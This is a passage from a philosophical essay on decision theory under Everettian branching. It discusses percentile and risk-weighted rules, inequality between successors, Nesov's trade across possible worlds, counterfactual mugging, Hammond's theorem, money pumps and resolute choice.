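If she considers the second branch alone, she prefers the sure 5, because in the split the successor with 0 has half the weight and the running total reaches 30% there. Once she includes a first branch containing 20, the successor with 0 has only a quarter of the total weight. The running total then reaches 30% at the successor with 12, so she prefers the split.

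Nothing in the second branch has changed. Let A be the sure 5, B the further split and C the 20. She prefers A to B, but she prefers ½B + ½C to ½A + ½C, which independence forbids. Changing the utilities can't remove the conflict, because her first preference requires u(5) to be greater than ½u(0) + ½u(12) and her second requires it to be smaller. Someone who multiplies each amount by its branch's weight and adds the results prefers the split both times, by 6 to 5 and then by 13 to 12.5.

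The example also shows a weakness of the percentile rule. In the second comparison she lets a quarter of her future get nothing, and she would choose the same way if that quarter were in agony. Someone moved by the shark bite would be unlikely to choose this way. Kent likes the rule for other reasons. It needs only a ranking of outcomes, without numerical utilities, and it usually isn't sensitive to extreme results in branches of tiny weight unless x is very close to 0 or 100.

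### Risk and inequality

A smoother rule comes from work on risk in a single world. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends people who make the Allais choices. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, keeps utilities and probabilities and adds a risk function r, which describes how much the agent cares about a given chance of doing better. If p is the probability of the better of two outcomes, the gamble is worth

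u(worse) + r(p)[u(better) − u(worse)].

The agent starts from the worse outcome, since she will get at least that, and adds the possible improvement multiplied by r(p). When r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. When r(p) = p², an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25 to her. She would swap that gamble for a sure 30, although the gamble's expected utility is 50. If there are more than two outcomes, she starts from the worst and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that much.

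We can check this against the Allais choices by setting the utilities of nothing, one million dollars and five million to 0, 1 and 2. The sure million is worth 1, and the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so she takes the sure million. In the second choice, the 11% chance of one million is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the 10% chance of five million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so she takes the chance of five million.

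The formula works just as well if p is the Born weight of the better-off successors. It then describes an agent who dislikes inequality between branches. To see why, suppose that r(p) = p² and that we pick two successors at random, each time in proportion to weight, and write down the utility of whichever is worse off. Both picks land on the better-off group with probability p², so on average we write down

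p²u(better) + (1 − p²)u(worse) = u(worse) + p²[u(better) − u(worse)],

which is Buchak's formula. It also equals the ordinary weighted sum minus p(1 − p)[u(better) − u(worse)], and the amount subtracted is half the average gap between two successors picked in this way. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, uses the same average gap.

So a risk-averse gambler of this kind values a lottery as if someone were going to draw twice and give her the worse prize, and an inequality-averse agent takes off something for the gaps between people. Both put the outcomes in order and give extra importance to the bottom of the list, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the list contains possibilities or successors. Kent includes a general family of such rules, for a "distribution engineer" who maximises

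Σ f₁(Uᵢ)pᵢ + Σ f₂(Uᵢ, Uⱼ)pᵢpⱼ + …

This is the rule with r(p) = p² if f₁ is zero, f₂ is the smaller of the two utilities, and there are no further terms.

The squared rule can produce a reversal too. If we raise the 12 in the percentile example to 13, the agent prefers the sure 5 to the split when she considers the second branch alone (5 against 3.25), but she prefers the split when she also considers the first branch, which contains 20 (9.06 against 8.75). With the original 12, the two options tie across both branches. Her preferences satisfy continuity, because they change smoothly with the weights, and they satisfy dominance, but no utility function represents them as a weighted sum. Wallace's reply to Price therefore doesn't cover her, and he has to rely on Diachronic Consistency, his axiom against conflict between an agent and her successors.

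Although risk aversion and inequality aversion have the same form, they needn't be equally reasonable. Kent, following Price, argues that an agent in many worlds can give reasons that her one-world counterpart can't, because all the successors she is comparing will exist. Someone could think Buchak is wrong about gambles but still use her formula for branches, or dislike risk in a single world but not mind if her successors are unequal.

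### "They are all me"

Greaves made a different reply to Price in a panel discussion in 2007. Price compares branching to a parent making a will, because both involve many recipients. Greaves compares it to a gamble in one world. The gambler has one future self and the branching agent has many successors, but in both cases every recipient is the agent herself, whereas the parent is not among the beneficiaries of the will. She takes this to be why expected utility suits branching but doesn't suit problems of justice.

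Price answers, as in the case of the reincarnated benefactor, that the only "me" decision theory needs is the one making the choice. Saying instead that the agent cares about all the recipients wouldn't help, because the same is true of the parent.

Greaves's own account of identity gives Price some further support. In Greaves's view, each successor is a future self of the earlier agent, but the successors are not future selves of one another. Someone who suffers at the dentist today will later enjoy healthy teeth. The legless twin has no such compensation, because he will never be the man with two good legs.

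Her reply does weaken the complaint about justice. People may accept risks for themselves that they may not impose on strangers, and the legless twin remembers signing the form. So an agent may add up her successors' welfare, but she doesn't have to.

### Following a rule over time

Wallace also objects that an agent whose successors disagree with her cannot carry out her plans. He uses this argument against a rule suggested by Adam Elga. In the example, a student prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics in half her branches and history in the other half. Wallace asks what would stop the successor studying history from switching to physics, since the switch wouldn't hurt her counterpart. If she would switch, the student's preferences violate Diachronic Consistency. If she wouldn't, she values studying history as a result of the plan more than studying physics in defiance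 of it, and the student can include that in her utilities and maximise their weighted sum.

People sometimes disagree with their future selves, as when someone asks a friend not to let him order another glass of wine. Wallace thinks we can cope with this because it is rare. But agents in a many-worlds universe branch trillions of times a second, and he argues that if such conflict were general, nobody could act on a plan.

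Kent concedes that the percentile rule can cause such conflicts. Suppose someone offers to pay you for every second you stand in a radiation field that has a 1% chance per second of killing you, and you judge by the 30th percentile. One second from now, the successor at the 30th percentile is alive and has the money, so you accept, and you will accept again every second for the same reason. But after 36 seconds you are dead in branches with more than 30% of the weight, so you would refuse a contract for a whole minute, even though you would agree to each second of it as it came.

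Kent replies that the rule is well defined once you settle on a timescale, and that most decisions come up separately. The extreme rules avoid the problem, because an agent who cares only about the worst-off successor refuses if there is any risk, and one who cares only about the best-off accepts as long as someone will survive. He also denies that rational agents must agree with their successors. People's values change, partly because of their choices, so in real life they agree with their later selves only approximately and over short periods. He thinks an agent can reasonably want one successor to be a king and another a beggar, while knowing that the beggar would become a king if he could. Wallace himself says that it may be callous, but isn't irrational, to make a copy of yourself for an unpleasant job and take steps to stop it shirking.

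The fact that people's values change is a weak defence of the percentile rule, because the rule puts an agent in conflict with herself even when nothing about her has changed. The king and the beggar are a better example, because the agent foresees the conflict and thinks the result is worth it. She still needs some way to make the beggar's branch turn out as she wants, unless the beggar shares her concern for the whole distribution, in which case there is no conflict.

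### What the weights settle

Unlike the parent's children, who have equal claims, an agent's successors have different weights. On Greaves's caring measure, a legless twin in a branch of tiny weight would have only a tiny claim. In a passage that Price quotes, Greaves is willing to say there is "less of" a low-weight successor, though she insists he is just as real.

Price answers that this gives no reason to discount a victim who will certainly exist. He doesn't see why a principle against deliberate harm should get weaker because there is less of the person harmed. He describes an alternative, Outcome Egalitarianism, on which every outcome with any weight has the same kind of claim on the agent. This view doesn't count branches, so their indefinite number isn't a problem for it. But nearly every outcome gets some weight whatever the agent does, so the view would give her very little guidance.

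In one of Kent's imaginary universes, the beings who run the simulation write a number in the sky of each successor universe, and the numbers add up to one. These numbers have the form of weights, but nobody has any reason to care about them. In another, the simulators secretly run three identical copies of the universe in which the tape shows 0 and only one of the universe in which it shows 1. Weights of 3/4 and 1/4 would then be a sensible guide to how much the two results matter. Kent argues that quantum mechanics gives each branch a number, its Born weight, but that we can't tell from the theory which of these cases the Born weights resemble.

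If Greaves is right about weights, she can answer Outcome Egalitarianism and anyone who would put protecting a successor above everything else, however small its weight. But the percentile rule and the squared rule also use the weights, so agents who follow them can agree with her about how much each successor matters.

### Rationality or taste

Some of these disputes do concern rationality. An agent with circular preferences can't act on them consistently, whatever she cares about. The "future self democrat" on Kent's list holds an imaginary election among her successors, and Kent accepts that her preferences can be intransitive. A rule is also faulty if it gives almost no guidance because every act leaves some weight on every disaster, or if it leads an agent to make plans that she knows her successors will abandon.

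Everyone agrees that other questions are matters of taste. Wallace lets an agent decide for herself how bad it is to lose both legs, but not how to combine the branches once she has decided this. Price thinks that branching makes the Deutsch–Wallace rule a matter of "mere preference". Kent compares the agent to parents, who may divide an estate equally or according to need, and nobody thinks reason requires either. Mandolesi examines the justification for each of Wallace's axioms and also concludes that they are not reasonable enough for rationality to require them.

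Price and Kent have the stronger case on inequality. An agent who follows the squared rule has transitive preferences, respects dominance and takes account of every weight. She conflicts with her successors only if they stop caring about the distribution she cared about. The case for preferring the equal will is much weaker, because that preference makes some successors worse off and none better off.

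Kent argues that if adding up utility by branch weight is only one of several permissible attitudes, then decision theory no longer explains why people came to accept the Born rule on the basis of experiments. That gives Everett's defenders a strong reason to hope that Wallace is right, but it isn't evidence that an agent who cares about inequality between her successors has made a mistake.

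## Whether value produced in one branch can count in another

An agent who dislikes inequality between her successors cares what happens in every branch, because she has a successor in each. It is less obvious why anyone would care what happens in a branch where she has no successor and never existed. Nesov's claim that possible worlds can trade with each other requires agents who do, because the trade depends on an agent in one world making things that an agent in another world values.

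### Two agents and a fork

In the discussion under *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Nesov describes a world that can go one of two ways with equal probability. Agent A develops in one branch and agent B in the other. A can produce U1 units of what A values, or a larger amount, U2, of what B values. Likewise, B can produce U1 units of what B values or U2 of what A values.

If each agent serves its own values, A's values get U1 in A's fork and nothing in B's, so A's expected utility before the fork is U1/2. If each serves the other's values instead, A's values get nothing in A's fork and U2 in B's, so A's expected utility is U2/2. The same holds for B in both cases. With U1 = 1 and U2 = 3, serving each other raises each agent's expected utility from 0.5 to 1.5.

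Nesov doesn't explain why an agent would be better at serving someone else. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, suggests that diminishing returns could be the reason. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where there is hardly any left. She can add 1 to her own utility by removing a little more, or add 100 to the utility of agents elsewhere by founding a happy society that makes art and does science. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art and interesting things has nearly run out of ways to make her world more interesting, but her world is full of suffering that she could easily relieve. Oesterheld's "multiverse" includes Everett's branches as well as distant regions of a very large universe.

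One participant in the discussion called Nesov's example an ordinary prisoner's dilemma spread over two worlds. The comparison is fair, because A would do best, at (U1 + U2)/2, if B served A while A served itself. But how the agents could carry out an exchange is separate from whether they would benefit from one.

### The "usable utility" objection

A commenter thought the agents would gain nothing by serving each other. When each agent serves itself, the utility appears in its own fork, where it can use it. If A and B serve each other instead, B's goods are in A's fork and A's goods are in B's, where their owners can't use them. The commenter considered such goods worthless unless the owner could trade them for something usable in its own fork, and Nesov had described no way to do that.

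The same commenter accepted counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a predictor asks for $100 after a coin toss and would have paid $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. There, the person willing to pay the $100 also gets the $10,000, in the outcome where he can spend it.

Nesov answered that the objection treats utility as a kind of good. Goods have locations, and people elsewhere can't use them. Utility measures how well things have gone by an agent's standards, counting all the consequences. Such a measure has no location, just as a person's net worth has none even when it includes a house in Spain. So if B doesn't value what A has made, A has produced no utility for B, and Nesov's example isn't about agents like these.

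Ordinary exchanges can work like this too. Suppose Anna lives in Lisbon and her mother in Oslo, while Erik lives in Oslo and his mother in Lisbon. Each agrees to visit the other's mother every week. Neither receives anything at home, and no goods travel between the cities, but both are better off because each cares about what happens in the other city. The deal would be worthless to Anna if she cared only about visits she received herself.

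The commenter then restated the objection, saying that A can't produce utility for B because B doesn't exist in A's world. Nesov replied that being absent from a world isn't reason enough to ignore it, since people care about what happens after they die. Hardly anyone would accept a penny a day for life in return for the eternal torture of everyone who outlives them, but a person who cared only about what happened while they were alive should accept the offer.

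The commenter still thought physical pleasure was a counterexample, because it is worth something to a person who is alive and nothing to one who is dead. Nesov's distinction already allows for this, because the same goods needn't be equally valuable in every world. Suppose B likes swimming and also wants herons to survive. In its own fork, B might prefer a swimming pool to a heron reserve. In A's fork, B can't swim, so the reserve is worth more to B, and A should build the reserve if it wants to serve B.

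The commenter eventually admitted confusing utility with the action that produces it. Nesov's conclusion followed from his stipulation that each agent could produce utility for the other. The commenter's only remaining objection was a "vague feeling" that Nesov had applied the argument to cases where the stipulation doesn't hold.

That feeling deserves more attention than it got. The stipulation means that B already values some of what happens in A's fork. Nesov showed what follows for agents with such values, but the only reason he gave to expect an agent to have them was the example of death. Another participant pointed out that a measure can depend on location. People often value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and an agent could likewise value a good less for being in another fork. Many positions are therefore possible between Nesov's and the commenter's.

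### When both agents gain

Nobody in the discussion worked out how much the agents have to care about each other's forks. The condition below follows from Nesov's example with a little algebra, though it is not his.

Let p be the probability of A's fork. Let U1 and U2 now measure goods by what they would be worth to their owner at home, and let d be the share of that value a good keeps when it lies in the other fork. If d = 1, location makes no difference, and if d = 0, the commenter's original objection is right. When each agent serves itself, A expects pU1 and B expects (1 − p)U1. When each serves the other, A expects (1 − p)dU2 and B expects pdU2. So A gains from the exchange if

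(1 − p)dU2 > pU1, or p/(1 − p) < dU2/U1,

and B gains if

pdU2 > (1 − p)U1, or p/(1 − p) > U1/(dU2).

Both gain only if p/(1 − p) lies between U1/(dU2) and dU2/U1. When U1 = 1 and U2 = 3, these limits are 1/(3d) and 3d.

| Share of value kept in the other fork (d) | Worth to the owner of 3 units made there | Values of p at which both gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
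| 0.4 | 1.2 | between 0.45 and 0.55 |
| 1/3 | 1 | none |
| 0 | 0 | none |

If d is below U1/U2 for both agents, the exchange fails just as it would if neither cared about the other fork at all. In Oesterheld's example, the agents can do a hundred times as much for each other as for themselves, so a d just over 1/100 would be enough for the exchange to work.

The limits on p assume that each agent devotes itself entirely to the other. If agents can divide their effort, both can gain from trade even outside those limits. Suppose d = 1 and A's fork has a probability of 0.9. A complete swap would lower A's expected utility from 0.9 to 0.3. But if A gives B a fifth of its effort while B gives A all of its effort, A expects 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.02 and B expects 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.54, up from 0.1. Some division of effort benefits both agents as long as both forks are possible and dU2 is greater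 than U1, but none does if dU2 is less than U1.

The agents also don't need to care equally about distant goods. If A values them fully and B values them at a fifth, a complete swap still benefits both when p is between 0.625 and 0.75. B gets little from each unit made in A's fork, but still gains because that fork is more likely. If B doesn't care about A's fork at all, A has nothing to offer B, however much A cares about B's fork.

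Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, derives a similar condition for many agents in parts of a large universe that cannot affect each other. He sorts agents into types by their values and circumstances. An agent gains from a compromise if the benefit it expects from agents of other types exceeds what it loses when agents of its own type compromise, with each weighted by how common it believes those types are. With only two types, this is A's condition above.

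In Treutlein's model, however, the two types can have different beliefs, and each may think it is the more common one, perhaps because its own existence is evidence of that. If A and B each assign 75% probability to their own type, each needs dU2 to be more than three times U1, and dividing the effort differently can't help both. Discounting distant goods has the same effect, because an agent that gives them half weight behaves like one that values them fully but thinks its own fork is twice as likely, relative to the other, as it really is.

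Treutlein also considers cases with diminishing returns, where agents split their resources between their own goals and the other type's. If value grows with the square root of resources and each agent thinks the two types are equally common, the best even-handed bargain has each agent put half its resources into the other type's goals. Each then does 41% better than if all agents pursued only their own goals. If each thinks the other type makes up only a quarter of the agents, the best share falls to a tenth and the gain to about 5%. The gain falls this quickly because each agent expects fewer partners and also has reason to do less for them. It falls more slowly if returns are logarithmic, because the returns on an agent's own goals then diminish faster.

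### What an agent can value from a distance

If A cares only about its own experiences, then d = 0, because B cannot give an experience to someone who isn't in its branch. B could build a being exactly like A and make it happy, but this helps A only if A regards the being as itself. The commenter's objection is correct for such agents, and an agent that cares only about physical pleasure has no reason to make Nesov's exchange.

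Concern for one's family after one's death is different, because it doesn't depend on being there. Nesov's two worlds share their history up to the fork, so anyone alive at the fork is alive in both. If A's grandparents are among them, B can look after them in its own world, where A was never born. A might care about these grandparents as much as the ones it knows, or think of them as near-strangers who share a past with its family. Neither attitude seems irrational, so d could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

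For someone who cares about the welfare of strangers wherever they are, d is 1. Such concern is less unusual than it sounds. The blog post *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* points out that people value entire histories, and not in proportion to the goods they personally receive. It gives the example of wanting the war in Darfur to end without expecting to gain anything from it.

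Oesterheld lists caring about the rest of the multiverse among the preconditions for his kind of cooperation. An agent that doesn't care about our part of it cannot benefit from anything we do here. But trade requires more than caring about every place. If A and B both want only the greatest total welfare everywhere, they share a goal, and each will already do whatever produces the most welfare in its own fork. They can gain from exchange only if they want different things and want them in each other's forks, as Oesterheld's two agents do. Fewer people meet this condition than care about strangers, and it is hard to say how many do.

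### Whose expected utility?

Nesov's comparison of U1/2 with U2/2 takes place before the fork, when neither A nor B exists. An expectation normally belongs to someone, but it isn't clear whose this one is.

It could belong to a founder who lives before the fork and leaves instructions for whichever agent develops. If she wants both agents' values to do well, Nesov's even fork is an easy case, because the exchange improves both and she doesn't have to weigh A's utility against B's. When p is 0.9 and the only choice is between a complete swap and none, she has to decide how much each matters, because the swap lowers A's expected utility from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises B's from 0.1 to 2.7. If she adds the two with equal weight, she will approve the swap and A won't, so her expected utility is not the same as A's.

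We could also say that A's and B's interests count even before either of them exists. Roberts (2017) argues in *Modal Ethics* that to work out what makes one possible world morally better than another, we have to consider other possible worlds as well as the actual one, including some with entirely different people in them. This is a reason for the founder to think about both agents, but it doesn't settle whether A has an interest in a world where A never lives.

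The remaining option is that the expectation is A's, and A calculates it later by asking what would have been best for its values before the fork. Whether A should care about the answer depends on whether the other branch is real.

In Nesov's example, only one of the forks becomes actual. Before that happens, someone with A's values can like the exchange without caring about anything unreal, because either fork may turn out to be the real one and d only measures how much A's goods are worth in a world without A. The comparison with death works well at this stage. But suppose the agents make the exchange and A's fork becomes actual. A's world then contains three units of goods for B, who doesn't exist, and nothing A wanted exists anywhere, including the goods B would have made for A. Death is no longer a good comparison, because the world after a person's death is real.

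The commenter never made this objection, but I would expect it to trouble most people more than the one about usability.

It also can't be answered by saying that A accepted the risk, since A didn't exist before the fork. An agent who existed then and made a plan would be in a different position, and whether she should keep to the plan once she knows the outcome is a separate question.

If the world branches in Everett's sense, both agents exist, and p is the Born weight of A's branch. The goods that B makes for A are real, although A will never see them. A can therefore approve of the exchange after the fork for the same reason as before it, without having to care about things that merely might have existed. This makes the case for trade stronger when both branches are real, although Nesov meant his example to show that even ordinary uncertainty allows trade.

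### Closed and open branches

Separability across branches is safe to assume if nothing that happens in one branch affects the other and no agent in one values anything in the other. An agent's ranking of what could happen in its own branch then cannot depend on the other branch, because nothing there changes what the agent gets or wants.

Everett's branches are almost causally isolated from one another. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) points out that they could in principle still interfere, though the probability is vanishingly small. It argues that whether we may ignore other branches is therefore not merely a metaphysical question, as it might be for possible worlds that could never interact. Copies in the same building are not isolated from each other at all, since one can use up a prize that the other would have won.

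Branches are open in the second way whenever d is above zero for somebody, but separability can still hold. Treutlein assumes that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the others, and notes that this is true of someone who wants the largest total welfare but not of someone who wants the highest average across the multiverse. Creating a person with a welfare of 5 always raises the total, but it raises the average when everyone else has a welfare of 3 and lowers it when everyone else has 8. Someone who cares about the average therefore can't rank the local outcomes without knowing about the other branches, and neither can the composer who wants two different works.

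Nesov's exchange raises a further difficulty, even for agents who add up the goods they value across both forks. Whatever B does, A would rather have the goods A values in its own fork than the goods B values, so A's preferences between local outcomes are separable. But A has a reason to make the goods B values only if B will make the goods A values in return. What A should do in its own fork therefore depends on what B would do in the other, although neither can affect the other.

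## Keeping to a plan after learning which branch one is in

In Nesov's fork, neither agent could make a plan, because neither existed until the world had gone one way or the other. An agent who exists beforehand can decide what to do in each branch. But when she learns which branch she is in, what she planned for it may look like a bad deal. Whether she should do it anyway matters for the independence axiom, because one of the main arguments for the axiom assumes that she will judge her options afresh.

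### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov described the best-known case of this kind on LessWrong in 2009. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have given it $100 on tails, and nothing otherwise. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor has explained the rules and asked for the money. You hadn't heard of this game until now, and you will never play it again.

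Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who would refuse is worth nothing. But once you know the coin landed tails, paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing.

Some people in the discussion under *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* thought you should refuse to pay. One argued that the game is over, so giving up $100 can't earn you anything in the other branch. Another thought Nesov had treated two problems with different answers as one. Suppose you have to submit a program that prints 0 or 1, where printing 1 means agreeing to pay. If the coin has already landed tails, printing 1 loses $100, so the program should print 0. If the coin hasn't landed yet, printing 1 wins $10,000 or loses $100 with equal probability, so the program should print 1. The commenter saw no reason to look for a single program that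 suits both situations.

Nesov answered that any rule you could adopt after the toss is one you could have adopted before it, by adding "if the coin lands tails". When you hear the news, you follow a rule that was already in your mind, even if you had never thought about it. This explains how a predictor could know in advance what you would do on tails, but it doesn't show that you should pay, because the rule that was best before the toss is not the one that looks best now.

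If the coin is a quantum measurement and many-worlds is true, a person who pays on tails has a counterpart, in a branch of equal weight, who receives the $10,000. On Greaves's account of identity, that counterpart isn't a future self of the person who pays, so a selfish successor might still refuse to pay, though not on the grounds that the prize doesn't exist.

Counterfactual mugging doesn't violate the independence axiom, because the axiom applies to comparisons between gambles that share a prize, and here the prize on heads depends on what you would do on tails. But an agent who violates the axiom can face the same conflict between its plan and its later choice even when there is no predictor.

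### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that independence follows from two conditions on how an agent chooses over time. His result is central to *On The Independence Axiom*, the forum essay that Ihor Kendiukhov (2026) published on LessWrong on 8 March. The conditions are:

- Dynamic consistency: when the agent reaches a choice that she has planned for, she does what she planned.
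- Consequentialism: when she reaches a choice, she considers only what is still possible from there on. (The ethical theory of the same name is a different thing.)

Suppose that with probability p you will get to choose between A and B, and otherwise you will receive C. If you get to choose, C is no longer possible, so by consequentialism you choose as you would have if C had never been possible. Say you choose A. By dynamic consistency, you must have planned to choose A, so before the uncertainty was resolved you preferred pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C. The same reasoning works for every C and every p above zero, so your ranking of A and B determines how you rank all such mixtures, as independence requires.

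The argument also assumes that you regard planning to choose A as equivalent to holding the lottery pA + (1 − p)C. You might not regard them as equivalent if you care about when you learn the result.

Branching makes it less clear what consequentialism requires. In a one-world lottery, the outcomes that are no longer possible will never exist, so ignoring them seems reasonable. After a quantum measurement, the other branches still exist, though the agent can no longer affect them. If "what is still possible" means only what can happen in her own branch, consequentialism rules out concern for the others, much as Wallace's Diachronic Consistency does. If it means every way the whole universe could still turn out, she can satisfy Hammond's conditions and still care how goods are spread across branches. The theorem then implies that her preferences satisfy independence among global outcomes,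 but not that they are separable.

### A trap for the Allais preferences

People often defend Hammond's conditions by describing what happens to agents who don't meet them. Schwarz outlines the argument in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility violates one of the axioms. Anyone who violates an axiom is disposed to make a series of choices certain to leave her worse off than she could have been.

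In the Allais example, suppose the draw from the hundred numbered tickets has two stages. The first stage reveals whether the winning ticket is among 1 to 11 or 12 to 100. If it is among 12 to 100, the agent gets nothing. If it is among 1 to 11, she gets either a sure million or a gamble with ten chances in eleven of five million and one in eleven of nothing. Like most people, she prefers a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Suppose also that she would take the sure million in a straight choice between it and the gamble.

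She starts with the right to the sure million if the ticket is numbered 1 to 11. Before the draw, a dealer offers to swap the million for the gamble, for a fee of $1. This turns an 11% chance of one million into a 10% chance of five million, so she pays. If the ticket turns out to be numbered 12 to 100, she has lost $1. If it is numbered 1 to 11, the dealer offers to swap the gamble back for the million, for another $1. She is now choosing between the gamble and a sure million, so she pays again. Whatever the ticket, she ends up $1 or $2 worse off than if she had never traded.

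The dealer can also exploit someone who prefers the gamble in a straight choice. With the utilities used earlier, Buchak's squared rule gives the gamble a value of 1.65 and the sure million a value of 1. To exploit this agent, the dealer pays a million on tickets 12 to 100. Before the draw, she will pay $1 to make the million certain on every ticket, because that is worth 1 to her and keeping the gamble is worth 0.99. If the ticket is among 1 to 11, she will then pay another $1 to get the gamble back.

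The trap works only if the agent is a consequentialist in Hammond's sense. She makes the last trade because she has stopped taking tickets 12 to 100 into account. If she keeps to her plan, she refuses that trade, and the dealer gets only the $1 she paid for a lottery she preferred. A dynamically consistent agent therefore avoids the trap, even if she still violates independence.

It isn't clear whether the trap works on real people. One commenter on Kendiukhov's essay searched briefly for experiments that used the Allais preferences to take people's money this way and found none.

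### Three ways of choosing over time

Decision theorists distinguish three ways an agent can handle a conflict between her present ranking and a later one. Each produces a different result in the first version of the trap.

| Way of choosing | Before the draw | If the ticket is among 1 to 11 | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays $1 for the gamble | Pays $1 to swap back | 11% chance of $1 million, less $1 or $2 |
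| Sophisticated | Refuses the gamble | Takes the sure million | 11% chance of $1 million |
| Resolute | Pays $1 for the gamble | Keeps the gamble | 10% chance of $5 million, less $1 |

A naive chooser does whatever looks best at each moment, without considering whether she will later change her mind. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and works backwards from them. She foresees that she would swap the gamble for the million if the ticket were among 1 to 11, so she doesn't pay for a gamble she would never keep.

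Kendiukhov first wrote that sophisticated choosers are immune to this kind of exploitation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that, on the usual definition, an agent has fallen into a money pump if she pays for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face. This can happen to a sophisticated chooser. Suppose she already has the gamble, along with a free right to exchange it for the sure million if the ticket is numbered 1 to 11. Before the draw, she would prefer not to use that right later, but she expects that she will. She will therefore pay $1 to cancel the right, although she could have kept the gamble for free by never using it. Kendiukhov accepted the correction and added it to the essay.

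Another commenter tried to make the losses unlimited with a story in which a driver finds a man dying in the desert. The driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $100 on arrival. The man values his life at a million dollars, but he knows that once he is safe he won't pay. For $999,999, a dealer promises to give him $100.01 if he pays the driver, and he accepts because this makes paying worthwhile. The dealer then promises him two cents if he doesn't pay, which makes not paying the better choice again, and offers to sell him another solution. A reply pointed out that the man accepts only because he thinks each new offer from the dealer is very unlikely. Anyone who is wrong every time will lose money, including someone who maximises expected utility.

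Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute chooser compares complete plans at the start, picks the best and carries it out without reconsidering. In the trap, unlike the sophisticated chooser, she gets the lottery she wanted from the beginning. According to Kendiukhov, she is only doing what anyone does when they keep a commitment that has become inconvenient.

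Keeping to the plan can be very inconvenient. If the winning ticket is among 1 to 11, she could have a million dollars for certain, but she takes a one-in-eleven risk of getting nothing because of 89 tickets she knows did not win.

### The mother who refuses a second toss

The economist Mark Machina told a story in 1989 that makes this kind of behaviour seem more natural. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin, who has studied decision theory, reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, telling him that he has had his chance.

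If the mother were a consequentialist in Hammond's sense, Benjamin would have a point. The first toss is over, and she can still either give Abigail the treat or toss the coin again. She preferred tossing a minute ago, so on this view she should prefer it now, and if Abigail wins again she should toss a third time. But few people would think her refusal is irrational.

Her refusal also fits what she wanted at the start. If she gave Benjamin but not Abigail another toss after a loss, his chance of getting the treat would be ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. She wanted the children to have equal chances, so that plan is worse by her own standards.

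Defenders of independence can again count the fair toss as part of the outcome. Once Abigail has won, the mother can have that outcome without tossing again, so she does not violate independence or need special resolve to keep to her plan.

In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Fallenstein (2012) responds to the example of a parent with one old car to give to one of two children. She asks whether the parent would be just as happy to let the children's "crazy old kindergarten teacher" say which of them was better behaved, provided either answer seemed equally likely. If not, the parent cares about more than each child's probability of getting the car, and should have objected earlier, to the assumption that only the probabilities of outcomes matter.

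Fallenstein adds that "each child had a 50% chance" only describes what the parent expected, and is not a fact about the world that anyone can try to bring about. This is plausible for an ordinary coin, but not for a quantum coin in a many-worlds universe, where each child gets the car in branches with half the total weight. If Machina's mother uses such a coin, giving Benjamin a second toss raises the share of treats that his successors actually receive from one half to three quarters.

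### Acting against one's preferences or changing them

Thornley also raised an objection to resolute choice from Johan Gustafsson, author of a 2022 book on money-pump arguments. If the resolute chooser still prefers the sure million when she turns it down, she is acting against her own preferences, which seems irrational in someone trying to get what she wants. If she now prefers the gamble, her preferences have changed, so resolute choice doesn't show that the original ones were safe to have.

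Kendiukhov replied that an agent can have preferences about the whole course of events from the start. She wanted a particular overall spread of prizes and still wants it when she reaches the second stage, so she is neither acting against her preferences nor changing them. Her preference for a sure million applies to a different situation, in which she has no other tickets to consider.

This position is consistent, but another commenter thought it gave up the reason for worrying about money pumps. Money pumps are bad because they leave the agent with less than she could have had. Turning down the option she now likes best does the same, so it's odd to guard against one loss and accept the other. An agent with Kendiukhov's preferences could deny that she prefers the option she turns down, but she would still have to explain why, with the million in front of her, she cares about tickets that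 didn't win.

Fallenstein raises a similar doubt. She accepts that people might escape every money pump by letting their choice at 12:01 depend on what they could have chosen at 11:59. But if the aim is to save as many lives as possible, she doubts that the better plan at 12:01 could depend on an opportunity that has already passed.

Keeping to the plan is easier to explain when the draw is a quantum measurement and the agent dislikes inequality between her successors. As with the earlier bets, a successor who shares that dislike keeps to the plan because she still prefers what it achieves. Gustafsson's dilemma doesn't arise for her, because the distribution that mattered before the draw still exists after it.

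A successor who cares only about her own branch does face the dilemma. Branching therefore gives agents a new reason to keep their promises only if they still care about the other branches after learning which one they are in.

### Updateless decision theory

Resolute choice only requires an agent to follow plans she has made. In counterfactual mugging she has no chance to make one, because she hears about the game after the coin has landed. Dai's updateless decision theory applies even then. Dai said in a comment on Kendiukhov's essay that the theory came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. Dai wrote up the theory in 2009, two months after the post on indexical uncertainty, and drew on the discussion there.

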